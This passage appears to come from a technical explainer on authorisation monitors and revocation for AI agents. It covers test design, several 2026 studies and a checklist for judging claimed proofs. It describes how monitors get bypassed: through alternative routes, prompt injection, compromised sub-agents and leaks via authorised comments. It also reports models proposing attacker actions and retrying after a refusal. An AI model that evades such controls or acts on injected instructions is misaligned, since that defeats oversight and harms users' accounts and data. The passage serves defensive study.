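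| Sufficient history | The developers of the monitor | Revoke the same grant after two histories that call for different decisions |
| An atomic check and effect | The operators of the service that carries out the action | Pause the service between the check and the effect, then revoke the grant |

For complete mediation, a list of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls around agents, warns that shell commands, browser automation, remote agents and recovery procedures can produce the same effect as a monitored tool. It recommends testing which effects an agent can produce, whatever the tools are called. In one of its test cases, an alternative route skips the monitor and the effect happens immediately, even though all the cryptographic checks on the normal route still work.

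Authenticity includes identifying the right principal for each request. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model server that reuses stored text for several customers. After an interruption left some of that stored data unwritten, the model, while serving one customer, produced a correctly formatted tool call that named another. This happened in all ten runs, although the experiment recorded the calls without carrying them out. A service that relied on the name in the call would act on the wrong customer's account, so it should take the identity from the authenticated session.

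Sometimes nobody can establish whether a premise is true. Zhu and Wang list nine premises for their method of confirming that a revocation is complete, and explain what follows if any one of them is missing. For example, without a trustworthy clock, they don't accept an expired credential as evidence that the grant has ended. Proofs about agents would be easier to use if they all included such a list.

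### Designing the tests

The paired histories from the ResidualAuth experiments can test both language models and monitors. A monitor that stores only the current permissions will get one history in each pair wrong.

A tester can test revocation at every step by repeating a successful run with a revocation in each possible position. If the agent's twelve payments happen one after another, and each has a proposal, a check and a commit, there are 36 events and 37 positions for a revocation. Two separate revocations can come in either order, which gives 38 × 37 = 1,406 runs. A program can run them all, but the tester must be able to pause the service between the check and the commit.

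The tests also need harmless changes, to catch monitors that refuse valid actions. Santos-Grueiro ran 96 tests on three small systems, giving each of four setups 12 actions that should succeed and 12 that should fail. The valid cases included an unrelated change and the loss of one grant while another remained. All four setups allowed every valid action. With no protection, all 12 invalid actions also went through, and checking the resource in a separate step beforehand still let nine through. The two setups that checked everything in the same step as the effect stopped all 12.

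To test late messages, the tester holds back a payment request until after the revocation, delivers it twice, or changes the order in which messages arrive. The service should use the permissions in force at the commit point and make each payment at most once. To test restarts, the tester shuts down the monitor just after it records a revocation and, in another run, just after a payment. Both the revocation and the running total must survive the restart.

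Testers should also tamper with the records. In one of Zhu and Wang's altered records, a message left its sender after the company had fixed the list of messages in transit. The researchers recalculated all the hashes, so their checking program could detect the change only from the impossible order of events.

Running competing sub-agents tests whether the monitor reserves money correctly. If two sub-agents each request €6,000 from a €10,000 budget at once, only one should succeed. Competition can also make an approval out of date without anyone revoking it. Zhang, Jing and colleagues ran two sessions of a coding agent on the same file. While the first session's edit was waiting for approval, the second session changed the file under its own approval. The first edit then overwrote the newer version. An attacker could cause this by controlling the timing, without any malicious text. The overwrite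 occurred in a single live run. In controlled tests, comparing the file's version before writing blocked all 160 conflicting edits.

Whoever writes these tests should work out the correct answers without using the monitor's code. Even then, the monitor and the program that grades its decisions can contain the same mistake about the policy, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges about his experiments.

### Tests of two delegation systems

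In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything the language model writes. Even then, a well-governed system must keep the agent within its delegated authority, make a stolen credential useless elsewhere and record who delegated what. They consider four threats: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, stolen credentials, injected instructions that lead an agent to seek extra permissions, and compromised sub-agents. From these they derive eight requirements, including attenuation, short-lived credentials, prompt revocation and enforcement outside the model.

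Dantuluri and Sundi compared the default settings of three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. None of the three frameworks met any of the eight requirements. The protocol met one fully and five partly, for instance by restricting each token to one server. The researchers ran the software only for LangGraph, and for the others they inspected the code or read the specification.

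The researchers also built a broker, a monitor that issues a narrower credential at every handover. It blocked the four threats in their test scenarios and resisted eleven attacks on its own design. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, though this mainly confirms that random changes don't produce a valid signature. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad credential. The ratio depends on the sizes the researchers chose for the environment and tasks, but adding tools to the environment doesn't increase what the sub-agent can do. The sub-agent can still misuse the actions in its task.

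A thief could use a stolen token by also presenting the victim's workload identity, which proves which program is making a request. Dantuluri and Sundi state this as an assumption of the design. They work for a company that sells a related product and haven't released the broker's code, and their tests used no live model. None of the eight requirements makes the check and the effect a single step. The only listed attack involving revocation uses a token whose parent is already revoked, so it doesn't test revocation between the check and the effect.

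The tests of *DelegateGuard* include live models. They combine five office tasks, three places to hide malicious instructions and three kinds of violation into 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate action. One small model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and another in 44. The monitor correctly blocked every proposal, since all of them fell outside the grant. It also stopped ten further violations that a fixed list of allowed destinations let through. In five of these, workers carried on after someone had cancelled the task, but the cancellation always came before the monitor's check.

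In longer conversations between agents, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all 45 legitimate tasks still succeeded. All nine leaks went through public code-review comments, which the agent had permission to write. The monitor ignores the text of a comment, so it treats a harmless comment and one containing a secret the same way. *DelegateGuard* proves that any monitor that ignores content has this problem wherever outsiders can read an authorised destination. In the terms of the replacement theorem, the action's effects are incompletely described, because "post a comment" omits what the comment reveals.

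In another test, the agents had permission to send data to one unnecessary outside address, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded with the same monitor. Proving that every action has a justification offers little protection if the original grant is too broad.

### What a comparison of specifications measures

*Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026), a 17 November draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards organisation, evaluates what specifications allow developers to build. It uses seven required criteria and an optional one, proof that the user of a credential holds its key. Three of the specifications show how much the results vary. OAuth is a widely used standard in which a server issues tokens, UCAN uses signed permissions that holders can delegate without contacting a server, and Cedar is a language for writing policies.

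| Required criterion | OAuth | UCAN | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating narrower authority | Through the server only | Yes | Partial |
| Telling the agent from the responsible person | Yes, with strong client authentication | Partial | Yes, within the policy model |
| Resisting confused-deputy attacks | Partial | Yes | No |
| Expressing policies | Partial | Partial | Yes, except for advisory rules |
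| Delegating in chains | Partial | Yes | No |
| Working across organisations | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Revocation by someone in the chain | Partial | Yes | Partial |

None of the specifications fully meets all seven. DIF therefore recommends combining them, for example by using signed permissions to carry authority and a policy language to express its limits.

All of them need a network connection to learn about revocations made elsewhere. DIF concludes that no specification defines what revocation means when the network is divided. But according to DIF's own comparison, one of them, KYA-OS, treats a permission as revoked when the revocation list is unreachable. That rule is safe for payments, but it stops legitimate work during an outage.

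These scores rate written specifications, so a faulty implementation of a highly rated one could still lose revocations. The criteria also don't cover whether the permission check and the resulting action are atomic. A payment service could use UCAN, which gets a "yes" for revocation, and still release the sub-agent's queued payment after the company revokes Mara's authority.

### Why a notice to the agent is not enough

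Telling an agent that its authority has ended is useful because the agent can then stop wasting effort or look for a permitted alternative. But a proof that relied on the agent obeying would need it to obey in every run, and in Santos-Grueiro's model study, notices reduced unauthorised changes without eliminating them for every model. Even a direct refusal may not change what the agent does. In one *DelegateGuard* run, the monitor refused to let a model send data to an outside address, and the model tried again on its next turn.

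The induction makes no assumption about what the agent will request, so the company can replace the language model without redoing the proof. The company would need to repeat any measurements of how often the agent obeys notices.

### Questions to ask about a claimed proof

1. Does the proof require permission when the system checks an action, when the action takes effect, or only when the task starts?
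2. Which kinds of change does it cover? Can the policy itself change during a task?
3. Who can create a grant or an approval, and could the agent produce one itself?
4. Can the agent cause the same effect without going through the monitor?
5. Does the recorded request include everything the action will do, including the effects of other programs it starts?
6. After a revocation, does the monitor have enough history to tell whether an independent grant still applies?
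7. Can a revocation arrive between the check and the effect? If the service uses reservations, how long do they last?
8. Would the proof still work if an attacker wrote every one of the agent's requests?
9. Does it apply to the running software or only to a model of it, and what evidence connects the two?
10. Did the tests count valid actions that the monitor refused as well as unauthorised ones that it allowed?
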